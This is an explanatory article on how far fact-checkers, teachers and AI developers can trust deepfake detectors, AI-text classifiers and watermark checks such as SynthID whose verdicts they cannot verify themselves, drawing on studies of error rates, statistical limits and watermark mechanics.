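# Relying on machine detectors whose verdicts people cannot check

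## When people cannot check a detector's verdict

A detector is a program that takes an item, such as an image, a text or the transcript of a conversation, and returns a score or label for one of its hidden properties. People now use detectors to judge whether a face is synthetic, whether a photograph carries an invisible watermark, and whether an AI system is trying to deceive its user. Often nobody can confirm the result by examining the item themselves. The people who must act on the result, such as editors, teachers and engineers at AI companies, then have to decide how far to trust the detector.

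In September 2026 a picture of Shabana Mahmood, the British home secretary, wearing a keffiyeh as a hijab spread on social media. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported in *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) that the image carried a SynthID watermark, which showed that it came from OpenAI's tools. SynthID, Google's watermarking technology, puts imperceptible signals inside an image, according to Kohli and Richardson's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (2025). Google names OpenAI among the companies adding these signals to their own output.

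A fact-checker who gets this result cannot confirm it by enlarging the picture, which would look the same if the program were wrong. Full Fact could check what had been changed because there was an original photograph, in which Mahmood wears neither the green coat nor a headscarf. The watermark could not have shown this. Google has told the charity that a watermark does not reveal whether AI made a whole image or only modified an existing one, according to Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*. When no original turns up, the fact-checker has little besides the program's result to rely on.

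### Checking the item and checking the detector

People who cannot check a detector's verdict on a particular item can often still check the detector. If they cannot tell by examining a picture whether a program's verdict on it is right, they may still be able to run the program on many pictures whose history is known and count its mistakes. Similarly, nobody can smell carbon monoxide, but a technician can release a measured amount of it beside an alarm and see whether the alarm sounds.

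The technician learns how often alarms of that kind fail. That helps them estimate how likely it is that the alarm in a particular kitchen was wrong last Tuesday, but they still don't know whether it was. Likewise, the fact-checker can know from testing that a watermark program seldom errs without knowing whether it erred on Mahmood's picture.

Outsiders can do some of this testing themselves. Since 7 October 2026, anyone has been able to run the SynthID check on a free website (The News International, *Google opens SynthID detector*, 2026). Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had flagged five images shared by politicians, although the people who posted them said they had not involved AI. It also reported that Google had updated the detector. A politician's word is weak evidence of where an image came from, but it was enough to start a useful inquiry into the detector,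 which examining the five images alone would not have done.

### Counting errors

A detector's verdict is the label or score it gives an item. The ground truth is the correct answer, which has to come from outside the detector. With enough verdicts and the ground truth for each, people can summarize the results in a table of four counts.

Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, provide a real example from an experiment on synthetic speech. They recruited 529 people, played some of them one recording at a time, and asked whether each was real or fake. About half the recordings were genuine and the rest came from a speech generator. The judges were people, but the arithmetic is the same for a program.

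| | Judged fake | Judged real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake clips | 1,841 | 681 | 2,522 |
| Real clips | 837 | 1,761 | 2,598 |

The detection rate is how often the judge flags items that have the property, here 1,841 of 2,522 fakes, or 73%. The false positive rate is how often the judge flags items that don't have the property, here 837 of 2,598 real clips, or 32%. The base rate is the share of all items that have the property, here 2,522 of 5,120, or 49%.

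Many detectors return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the detector flags an item. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real items. People have thresholds of a sort too, and Mai and colleagues suspect that their listeners called so many real clips fake partly because the briefing had told them to expect fakes.

The base rate strongly affects how much a flag should change anyone's belief. The experimenters set it at about a half, but outside the laboratory it can be almost anything. AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026), but the charity picks suspicious material to check, so the share among all pictures online could be very different.

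AI developers face the same difficulty with their own systems, whose work can be too long, too fast or too advanced for a person to judge well unaided. Methods for supervising AI systems on such work are called scalable oversight. For example, the item might be a thousand-page proof, and the hidden property might be that it contains an error.

### Finding out whether reviewers can check

Reviewers' own opinions are poor evidence of whether they can check an item for themselves. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge whether video clips with sound were real or fake, then asked how confident they were overall. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 12 or 13 percentage points on both sets of clips in the study.

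The better evidence comes from known-answer cases, items whose ground truth is certain because of how or when they were made. For example, a tester can mix generated faces with genuine photographs, keep the proportion secret, and compare reviewers' verdicts with what guessing would produce.

Guessers can be trusting or suspicious, but since nothing they perceive separates fakes from real items, they flag both at the same rate. The number to look at is therefore the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate. Mai and colleagues' listeners had a gap of 41 points, so they could certainly hear something. When exactly half the items are fake, accuracy carries the same information:

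accuracy = 50% + (detection rate − false positive rate) / 2

Accuracy can mislead badly when the numbers of real and fake items are unequal. If a quarter of the items are fake, a reviewer who calls everything real scores 75% without examining any of them.

Luck also affects scores. Someone who guesses on 100 items, half of them fake, will score between about 40% and 60% roughly nineteen times in twenty, so a score of 57% on such a test is weak evidence of skill. With 1,000 items, the range narrows to roughly 47% to 53%.

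The test also has to resemble the job. Mai and colleagues gave other listeners a real and a synthetic version of the same sentence and asked which was fake. They chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 70% for people who heard one clip at a time. A bank clerk listening to a suspicious caller has no genuine copy of the same sentence for comparison. What reviewers know beforehand can matter even more. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of recent studies, describes a small experiment on conversation by Kober, Streit and Wood in which participants who knew that their partner might be a chatbot identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who were not warned.

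### What people manage on their own

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found that people judged deepfakes (AI-made media designed to look real) with a pooled accuracy of 55.5%. The 95% confidence interval, 48.9% to 62.1%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result in one experiment, in which 1,276 people in North America made 124,187 judgments in a survey that imitated scrolling through a news feed. Of those judgments, 51.2% were right.

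| Medium | Diel and colleagues: pooled accuracy (95% interval) | Results in the pool | Cooke and colleagues: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% (38.2–83.2) | 8 | 53.7% |
| Images | 53.2% (42.1–64.6) | 18 | 49.4% |
| Text | 52.0% (37.4–65.9) | 15 | – |
| Video | 57.3% (47.8–66.6) | 26 | 50.7% silent, 54.5% with sound |

Diel and colleagues conclude that people's detection was not significantly above chance, which does not establish that people are guessing. The interval for images is compatible with both guessing and being right nearly two-thirds of the time, and the interval for audio is so wide that it rules out very little. Their other measures gave similar or lower results, including 39%, below chance, in an analysis by odds ratios. Training with feedback, help from AI and exaggerating the telltale distortions raised accuracy to 65%, with an interval entirely above 50%.

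Participants in Cooke and colleagues' experiment mostly answered "real", whether or not the item was synthetic. They were right about 64.6% of the authentic items and only 38.8% of those with synthetic content. This means they flagged about 35% of the real items as synthetic, only some three points below the rate for synthetic ones. For clips with sound, participants chose among four answers (synthetic picture, synthetic voice, both or neither), so chance accuracy there may not be 50%.

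People were less accurate on human faces (46.6%) than on landscapes (54.7%). Those who called themselves highly familiar with deepfakes scored 51.9%, only slightly better than those who had barely heard of them (51.1%). Accuracy on the same clips rose from 50.7% to 55.9% when people could hear the speaker.

Cooke and colleagues confirmed that the fakes they had collected from existing sources were fake by finding visible flaws in them. That should have made the test easier than real life, but people still scored near 50%. All the synthetic items date from before 2024. Diel and colleagues last searched for papers in October 2024, so their pool contains nothing from the generators of 2025 and 2026.

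### Where people beat the program

When people cannot tell real from fake, a program may not be able to either. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) compared people and algorithms on the same kinds of item. For still faces, 2,203 students at the University of Florida each rated 200 images, half of them photographs and half generated by StyleGAN2. For video, 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second clips of people talking, half of them fakes, mostly made by swapping or altering a face.

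On faces, one algorithm was right 97% of the time and another 79%, while the students were at chance. On video, the students were right 63% of the time, and the two video algorithms 49% and 39%. The table gives the better algorithm in each part and treats "fake" as the positive answer, although Pehlivanoglu and colleagues use "real".

| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Detection rate | False positive rate |
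|---|---|---|
| Faces, students | 31% | 33% |
| Faces, algorithm | 97% | 3% |
| Videos, students | 50% | 25% |
| Videos, algorithm | 83% | 86% |

The video algorithm's 83% is misleading because the program flagged nearly everything, real clips slightly more often than fakes. A stricter threshold would not have fixed this. Its scores ran from 0 for real to 1 for fake, and 63% of them were above 0.9, so even with a threshold of 0.9 it would have flagged 63% of the clips, when only half were fake. A reviewer who trusted the program over their own judgment would have done worse than one who ignored it.

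In this video test, people outperformed two older algorithms working on unfamiliar material, so the result does not establish a general human advantage. Neither algorithm had been trained on the collection that supplied the clips, and Pehlivanoglu and colleagues left out newer algorithms that had, because those might already have seen the test items. The result fairly represents what can happen when somebody downloads a detector and uses it on new videos, but it is weak evidence about the best detectors. Hashmi and colleagues cite earlier work on another collection in which detectors scored between 87.5% and 97.5% and people scored 63.3%.

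The averages also hide differences between people. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues scored each student by the area under the curve, which is the probability that the student rates a randomly chosen fake face as more fake-looking than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The mean for faces was 0.53, but individuals ranged from 0.31 to 0.92. If every student had guessed on the 100 real and 100 fake faces, the scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.04, but the actual figure was 0.08. So some students could probably tell the fakes from the real faces, and a few seem to have consistently mistaken one for the other. None of the traits in the study, from analytical thinking to digital literacy, predicted who would do well on faces, so an organisation that wants to know how well its own reviewers do has to test them.

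These stimuli are also old. The faces come from StyleGAN2, which researchers were already testing people on in 2021, and the videos come from a collection published in 2020. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues removed the generated faces with obvious flaws, so the rest are harder to identify than a random sample of StyleGAN2's output. It is unclear how they compare with the output of a 2026 generator.

### The recent picture

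Ramos's April 2026 review, which covers 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026, is the best guide to newer material. Seventeen studies, with 2,285 participants, found no good evidence that people beat chance. Six, with 916 participants, found that people could tell the difference. The other seven drew no explicit conclusion.

Accuracy clearly differed by medium. Ramos extracted 34 estimates of accuracy from the 30 studies. The confidence interval was wholly above 50% for all three voice estimates and three of the seven image estimates, but for only two of the 24 text estimates. Average accuracy was 58% for personal statements, essays and scientific manuscripts, where a reader's job is to judge the author.

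The count for text probably makes people look slightly worse at detection than they are. Ramos calculated the intervals from the number of raters, regardless of how many items each judged, so with two raters even a perfect score gives an interval that reaches down to about 34%. This hides a striking exception in the study by Goodman and colleagues, where two people who rate applicants to a physical therapy programme picked out AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. But expertise does not reliably produce such scores. In another of the studies, members of a medical school admissions committee scored 56% on much the same task.

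A listener who is right 60% of the time does better than chance but is still too unreliable to confirm or overrule a detector's verdict. Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested 294 listeners on cloned voices, and theirs is one of the three voice results above 50%, yet they titled their paper "People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones".

These studies are somewhat less current than their publication dates suggest. A 2026 paper on medical exam questions tested people on text from GPT-4o, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since. Ramos looked only for studies of text, images and voice, not video. Hashmi and colleagues published their experiment on video in November 2026, but they used two older collections, one of them the 2020 set that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also used. Their participants scored 63% and 60% on first viewing. They then learned the correct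 answer for every clip, watched the same clips again in a new order, and reached only 68% on each set. On the second viewing they missed fewer fakes but flagged real clips as often as before. If people do this poorly on old fakes even after learning the answers, there is little reason to expect them to do better on new ones, but none of these studies measured that.

Högemann, Betke and Thomas, whose work Ramos also covers, showed 104 adults photorealistic images of landscapes, buildings and interiors from several generators. Participants identified 63.7% of the AI-generated images overall, but only 29% of those from one model, FLUX.1-dev. A picture desk that had tested itself on the other generators would have believed it could catch most fakes, and would have been wrong once its sources switched to FLUX.

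A finding that people cannot check a detector's verdict therefore applies only to the reviewers and medium tested, and to the generators in use at the time. Some text readers may do as well as Goodman's two raters, even if a general study suggests they can't, and listeners who could hear the flaws in a cloned voice in 2023 may no longer hear them. It makes sense to repeat the test whenever a new generator comes into wide use, or the reviewers or medium change. The test can be quick, since the Florida students completed 200 faces and a set of psychological questionnaires in about 100 minutes.

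## What a trained classifier's verdict rests on

When reviewers cannot check a verdict, it helps to know how the detector reached it. Many detectors of AI-generated text and images are trained classifiers, which learn from labelled examples which features separate AI-generated items from others. Nobody gives them rules for doing this, so what they learn depends on the examples.

### From examples to a label

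Developers train a classifier on items whose origin they know, such as photographs labelled "real" and the output of image generators labelled "fake". Emi and Spero's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes a commercial text detector trained on human writing and AI-written counterparts called mirrors. The developers trained a neural network, then collected human texts that it wrongly flagged as AI-written, up to 10,000 for most kinds of writing. They generated a mirror for each of these texts, added the new examples to the training set and trained the network again.

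Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until it gives fakes high scores and real items low ones. The network may use any feature that helps separate the two. In images this can be noise or inconsistent edges, according to Yang, Goenawan and colleagues' *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026). In text, the features include word choice, punctuation and sentence structure. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch says that frequent em dashes or the word "delve" can contribute to a flag, although detectors weigh patterns across the whole piece.

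For a new item x, the network returns a number f(x), which can be negative or positive. A standard formula turns this into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

An f(x) of 0 gives a score of 50%, and an f(x) of 3.5 gives 97%. The program compares the score with a threshold, typically 50%, and displays a label. Some text detectors also have a "mixed" label for writing that seems partly human.

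### What the score measures

Yang and colleagues give the value of f(x) for an ideally trained network:

f(x) = log [P(x | training fakes) / P(x | training real items)] + log [share of fakes in training / share of real items in training]

Here P(x | training fakes) is the probability of getting this item from the source of the training fakes. Everything on the right-hand side describes the training collection. If half the examples were fake, the last term is zero, and the score measures how much better the item fits the training fakes than the training real items. Inferring from the score whether a machine made the item is only safe if the training examples resemble the material people now want to check.

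Weixin Liang and colleagues showed in 2023 that this inference can fail badly, as Schnell recounts in *Who Wrote This?* (2026). They ran seven text detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors flagged an average of 61.3% as machine-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained machine-written words.

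Much of the problem came from several early detectors' reliance on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text's words are to a language model. Machine text tends to be unsurprising, but so does the writing of people with a limited vocabulary in a second language. Newer detectors need not have this fault. Schnell also describes work by Jiang and colleagues, who trained detectors on essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test. These detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, with no sign of a disadvantage for non-native writers. However, the training and test essays came from the same exam.

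A displayed "97% AI" may be a probability, but Schnell points out that it could also be the share of sentences that look machine-written, or a percentile within some reference collection. Even when a network's scores for "real" and "fake" add up to 100%, 97% of the items it scores as 97% fake are not necessarily fake. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives an example of an image network whose scores were too close to 0 and 1. Correcting such scores takes a separate step, called calibration, and the correction can stop working when conditions change.

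In late 2022, a detector gave a passage from science blogger Janelle Shane's 2019 book a score of 98.7%. NPR reports Callison-Burch's explanation that many detectors measure how predictable a text is, and that texts are unusually predictable to the language models trained on them. The detector may have measured predictability correctly, but that measurement could not show why the passage was predictable.

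### What the label leaves out

A label such as "AI" also doesn't show how people and machines divided the work. Some scientific conferences let peer reviewers use a language model to polish a review but not to write it. To enforce this rule with a detector, a conference needs one that can distinguish human text polished by a model from text the model generated. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether five detectors could do this.

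The researchers started with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, before reviewers had modern chatbots. They then used language models to polish these reviews and to generate new ones of the same papers. In one category, the model expanded a human reviewer's main points from about 163 words on average to about 679. For polishing, they told the model to preserve the content and discarded any result more than a quarter longer than the original.

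The table covers the harder part of the test, which uses newer models such as GPT-5 and at least four prompts per category. It counts only reviews labelled "AI", not those labelled "mixed", to give reviewers the benefit of the doubt.

| Kind of review | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from the paper and official guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |
| Generated with extra reviewing advice | 99.3% | 95.8% | 68.2% |
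| Generated from a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| Written by a person, polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Written by a person | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Pangram and GPTZero are commercial classifiers. Fast-DetectGPT is a free program that is not trained on labelled examples. It applies a statistical test based on a language model's word probabilities. Two other free programs caught fewer than half of the generated reviews in each category.

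The commercial detectors were good at telling human reviews from fully AI-written ones, although Pangram's perfect record on human reviews may overstate its accuracy, because those reviews had been public for years and Pangram could have trained on them. The errors on polished reviews matter more for enforcing the rule. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If a third of the reviewers had polished their text as the rules allowed, a 3.1% error rate would mean nearly 800 false accusations. The risk to an honest reviewer also depends on which chatbot they used. Pangram wrongly labelled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5, but 5.5% of those polished by Qwen 3, a Chinese open-weight model.

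The two companies also seem to define human and AI writing differently. Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews "human", while GPTZero did so for only 10.5% and called most of the rest "mixed". When a model had expanded a person's own assessment, Pangram usually labelled the review simply "AI". Pangram's maker announced that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, another AI conference, were fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues think this figure probably includes reviews that people partly wrote, and their results support this.

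A detector could instead look at whose ideas a review contains. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) compared each review's claims with those in AI-generated reviews of the same paper. Different models tend to make similar points, while people's points vary more. The classifier mislabelled fewer than 3.5% of the AI-polished human reviews as AI-generated. The commercial detectors in Saha and colleagues' test had about the same error rate on different reviews, so looking at the ideas has not yet clearly solved the problem.

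### Unfamiliar generators and unfamiliar originals

Saha and colleagues also trained a classifier on the reviews. When the test reviews came from the same models and prompts as the training examples, it caught at least 99.9% of the generated ones and flagged 1.4% of the polished ones. They then left one language model at a time out of the training set. Leaving out GPT-5 made almost no difference. Without Llama 3.1, the classifier missed between 8% and 14% of that model's reviews, depending on the category. Without Qwen 3, it still caught every generated review but wrongly flagged 11.5% of those Qwen had polished. A conference organizer could not have predicted which of these results the next model would produce.

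Image detectors' scores can drop far more when the generator changes. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a detector trained on scientific figures from Google's Nano Banana generator recognized 97.6% of other Nano Banana figures but only 28.4% of those from OpenAI's GPT. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), a detector called B-Free scored 98.9% on images from the old generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 72.1% on images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. None of the twelve detectors in that comparison, including retrained versions, scored above 76.4% on GPT-Image-2.

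Yang and colleagues think this happens because detectors learn to detect flaws typical of their training fakes. A new generator may not produce those flaws, so its images get low scores and the detector labels them "real". The scores often shift together, so moving the threshold can recover much of the lost accuracy. But someone first has to notice the shift and collect a sample of the new images.

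Detectors can also mistake real items for fakes when the real items are unfamiliar. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) tested 95 video detectors in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*. Average accuracy was 61.0% on a standard benchmark and 53.7% on a set that included videos volunteers had recorded at home on their own phones. People scored 78.4% on the home videos. The detectors' errors were mostly real videos mistaken for fakes, as were those of the better video algorithm in Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' study.

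The same thing happens with text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used an open version of Pangram with a threshold that flagged 1% of human text in a benchmark. On web pages collected as a human-written control, the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. These rates are somewhat too high as error rates, because any machine text flagged among the control pages counts as an error. But the false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the detector was partly reacting to page templates.

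Photographs also change as people share them. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) measured the effect of JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding detail. As the quality setting fell from 100 to 30, the accuracy of one detector, GAPL, dropped from 91.3% to 74.7%. The paper's own detector lost only about two points, so developers can reduce this loss. Many standard benchmarks use clean images straight from the generator, as *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) points out, so their results may not apply to screenshots or compressed copies. A detector can also learn to recognize compression instead of AI if the real and fake examples in its training collection have been compressed by different amounts. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found this problem in one of its own collections.

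People who deliberately disguise AI-generated content can lower detection rates further.

### Real news photographs flagged as fake

NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation, tested five image detectors in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026). It took 15 authentic images related to the Iran war from sources such as Reuters and The New York Times, and used AI to make two altered versions of each. One version had improved lighting and a blurred background. The other changed the image's meaning, for example by adding smoke over a nuclear site. NewsGuard counted any score of 50% or more as a flag.

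| Tool | Authentic images flagged | Lightly retouched images flagged | Heavily altered images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 or 11 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

NewsGuard gives Hive's last result as nine images but also as 73%, which would be eleven.

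The tools together wrongly flagged authentic images in 10 of 75 checks, or 13%. ScamAI's co-founder told NewsGuard that detectors generally need high-resolution images, and the head of AI or Not also mentioned low image quality. ZeroGPT's chief executive blamed resizing and compression, along with unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, which he said are common in pictures from conflict zones. These explanations fit the compression results above, but NewsGuard did not test them by running the same pictures at several sizes and qualities. If the explanations are right, the tools are least reliable on some of the pictures journalists most need to check.

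Fifteen pictures are too few to rank the tools. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of such images would still get all 15 right about one time in five. Hive got all 15 right but misjudged a video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café. Social media users cited Hive's score of 96.9% as proof that the video was fake, but comparisons with other footage of the café confirmed that it was real. NewsGuard suspects that a filter or light edit had blurred the background.

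The results for retouched images depend on what each detector counts as AI-generated. ScamAI's co-founder said the company's tool classifies a real picture as manipulated if it detects any AI filter, while Sightengine's founder said its basic model looks for images that AI has generated or heavily edited. A newspaper that wants to know whether an event happened needs a different label from a photography competition that bans AI retouching.

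### The limit on any detector

Better training examples can fix some of these errors, but they cannot help when a person and a machine might have produced exactly the same text. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text to work out how much this limits every possible detector. TV is the largest difference, across all sets of texts, between the probability that a machine's text belongs to the set and the probability that a person's does. It is 0 if the two sources produce every text with the same probability and 1 if they never produce the same text.

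The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

If the total variation distance between human and machine texts is 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts. To catch 90% while still flagging only 1% of human texts, the distance would have to be at least 0.89.

This also limits the area under the curve, the measure by which Pehlivanoglu and colleagues scored their students. Suppose one plots the highest possible detection rate against the false positive rate, both from 0 to 1. The line starts at TV, climbs to 1 and stays there. Above it is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the area below is

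1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection would get harder as models learned to write more like people. In their experiments with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, larger versions had a smaller estimated distance from human text.

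Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues accepted the formula in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), but replied that more text increases the distance. For example, suppose human and machine passages differ only in a habit of style that appears in 40% of human passages and 60% of machine ones. TV is then 0.2, and the best verdict on a single passage is right 60% of the time. With 25 independent passages from the same source, judging by whether most of them show the habit is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 passages about 98%. In one of the paper's experiments, a simple classifier's area under the curve rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two sequences of text instead of one.

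This helps more with a social media account that has thousands of posts than with a single student essay. Passages from one essay share a topic, so they are not independent, and Chakraborty and colleagues' extension of the theorem requires more text when passages are dependent. Mixed writing also weakens the evidence. Under a bound in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025), a detector needs four times as much text for the same guarantee when half of a machine text is made human-like.

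Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, adds that people differ in how close their writing is to a machine's. If 10% of students write within a total variation distance (TV) of 0.05 of AI output, any detector that catches 80% of AI essays must wrongly flag at least 75% of those students' own essays, which makes the false positive rate across all students at least 7.5%. Garland chose these numbers as an illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. He considers them plausible partly because Liang and colleagues found a 61.3% false positive rate, but a poor detector can make many mistakes even when the two kinds of text are easy to separate.

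Low error rates are more informative. The gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate cannot exceed TV, so a large measured gap means that TV is large. In Saha and colleagues' harder test, Pangram caught 97% of the reviews generated from basic prompts and flagged none of the human ones, which puts TV at about 0.97 or more. GPTZero's results give about 0.95. By Garland's inequality, they also mean that at most about 1% of the human reviews came from people who write within 0.05 of AI output. The TV estimates could be somewhat high if the detectors had trained on the human reviews, but they are far above the 0.2 to 0.4 that Garland cites for somewhat shorter passages from GPT-3 models.

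For complete texts of a few hundred words, current error rates therefore support Chakraborty and colleagues. The theoretical limit does not explain the mistakes on polished reviews either, since Pangram's gap between polished and generated reviews was still at least 89 points. Some of those mistakes may be unavoidable, but a better detector might avoid others. Very short texts remain harder to classify, and a large difference between one model's output and one group's writing may not hold for the next model or for other writers.

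## What a watermark check's verdict rests on

A watermark is a difference between human and machine output that the developer adds on purpose, whereas trained classifiers depend on whatever differences already exist. A secret number, called the key, determines a pattern in the text or image that people cannot perceive, and a detector with the same key can test for that pattern. In the simplest schemes, the detector does not have to learn what human or AI writing looks like, and a formula gives its false positive rate in advance. However, some of the formula's assumptions fail on real text.

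### How a key marks a text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how probable each possible next token is, then uses a random number to choose one. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey", where the choice hardly matters. A watermarking program calculates the random number for such choices from a key and the few words that came before. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the words of a text fit it.

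The "green list" scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, is the easiest to follow. At each step, the key and the previous token determine which words in the vocabulary count as green. Suppose half of them do. The program makes the green words somewhat more probable, and the model then chooses as usual. People who write without the key use green words about half the time, by chance. The detector recomputes the green list for each position and counts the green words.

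Say it scores 200 words and finds that 128 are green, when chance would give about 100. Wang and Li (2026), in *ByteMark*, give a general formula for measuring such a surplus. When half the vocabulary is green and the detector scores n words, it becomes

z = (green words − n/2) / √(n/4)

Here z = (128 − 100)/√50 = 3.96. The p-value is the probability that a text without the watermark would score at least this high, which is about 0.00004, or one in 25,000. For a 50-word passage with the same share of green words, z = (32 − 25)/√12.5 = 1.98, and p is about 0.024. A detector that flags texts with a p-value below 1% would flag the longer passage and miss the shorter one.

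These p-values come from the bell curve, which only approximates the distribution of green-word counts. An exact calculation gives 0.00005 for the long passage and 0.032 for the short one, so the approximation makes short passages look like stronger evidence than they are. Even an exact p-value is only the probability that an unmarked text would contain at least this many green words, not the probability that this text is unmarked, which also depends on the base rate of marked texts.

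### The tournament in SynthID-Text

Making green words more probable can change what a model writes. Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, avoids this by holding a tournament between words the model might have chosen anyway. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, illustrate it with three rounds. The program first draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times. It then combines the key with the last four tokens to give every word in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each round. The candidates pair off at random, and in each pair the one with the higher number for that round advances, with ties decided by coin toss. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

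Each word keeps its original probability when averaged over the random numbers. Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark and found no significant difference in how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

To check a text, the detector works out the numbers again and averages them over all tokens and rounds. Unmarked text should average 0.5. How far marked text rises above this depends on how much choice the model had, as Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google’s SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, show. If C is the probability that two paired candidates are the same word, then

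expected number for the winner = (3 − C) / 4

When both candidates are the same word, the winner has a 1 half the time. When they differ, the winner has a 1 unless both have a 0, so it has a 1 three times in four. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, C, the chance that both candidates are the same word, is 0.5 in the first round, and the winner's expected number is 0.625. If only one word fits, C is 1 and the expected number is 0.5, the same as in unmarked text. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". The surviving candidates also become more alike as the tournament goes on, so later rounds add less evidence.

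Most of Dathathri and colleagues' experiments used 30 rounds. With that many rounds, Omidi and colleagues' formula gives a threshold for a 1% false positive rate of 0.515 on average for a 200-token text and 0.530 for a 50-token text. A shorter text therefore needs a higher average to be flagged, even though the model has no more choice per word when writing it.

Omidi and colleagues write that in the original experiments, SynthID-Text caught 85% of 400-token answers from a small Google model, with the false positive rate set at 1%. That result used the Bayesian score, which is more sensitive than the simple average. The Bayesian score compares how probable the whole set of numbers would be in marked and in unmarked text. It then adds a term for the share of texts that carry the watermark, which the developers estimate from labelled examples. Trained classifiers have a similar term for the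 mix of fake and real items in their training collection.

The Bayesian score is more sensitive, but there is no formula for how often unmarked texts will exceed a given value, so developers have to set the threshold by scoring a sample of unmarked text.

### Held-out images and the option to abstain

Google's image watermark also gets its threshold from samples. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe one neural network that adds the watermark to a finished picture and another that looks for it and returns a score. Some other image watermarks hide a string of bits, and their detection relies on the assumption that bits read from an unmarked picture behave like fair coin tosses. Gowal and colleagues say this assumption usually fails because the network that reads the bits has its own biases.

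They propose scoring n unmarked pictures that the developers have set aside, and comparing each new picture with them:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If four of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. The smallest p-value this sample can produce is one in 10,000. To test at a false positive rate of one in a million, the developers would need about a million unmarked pictures.

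A second p-value, calculated from marked pictures, measures how unusual it would be for one of them to score as low as the new picture. A damaged screenshot might score higher than nearly all the unmarked pictures and lower than nearly all the marked ones. The detector can abstain in unclear cases, which lets its developers limit both false positives and misses. Dathathri and colleagues describe a similar option for text. A fact-checker who is told that a check was inconclusive can look for a better copy of the picture, but might stop looking if told "no watermark found".

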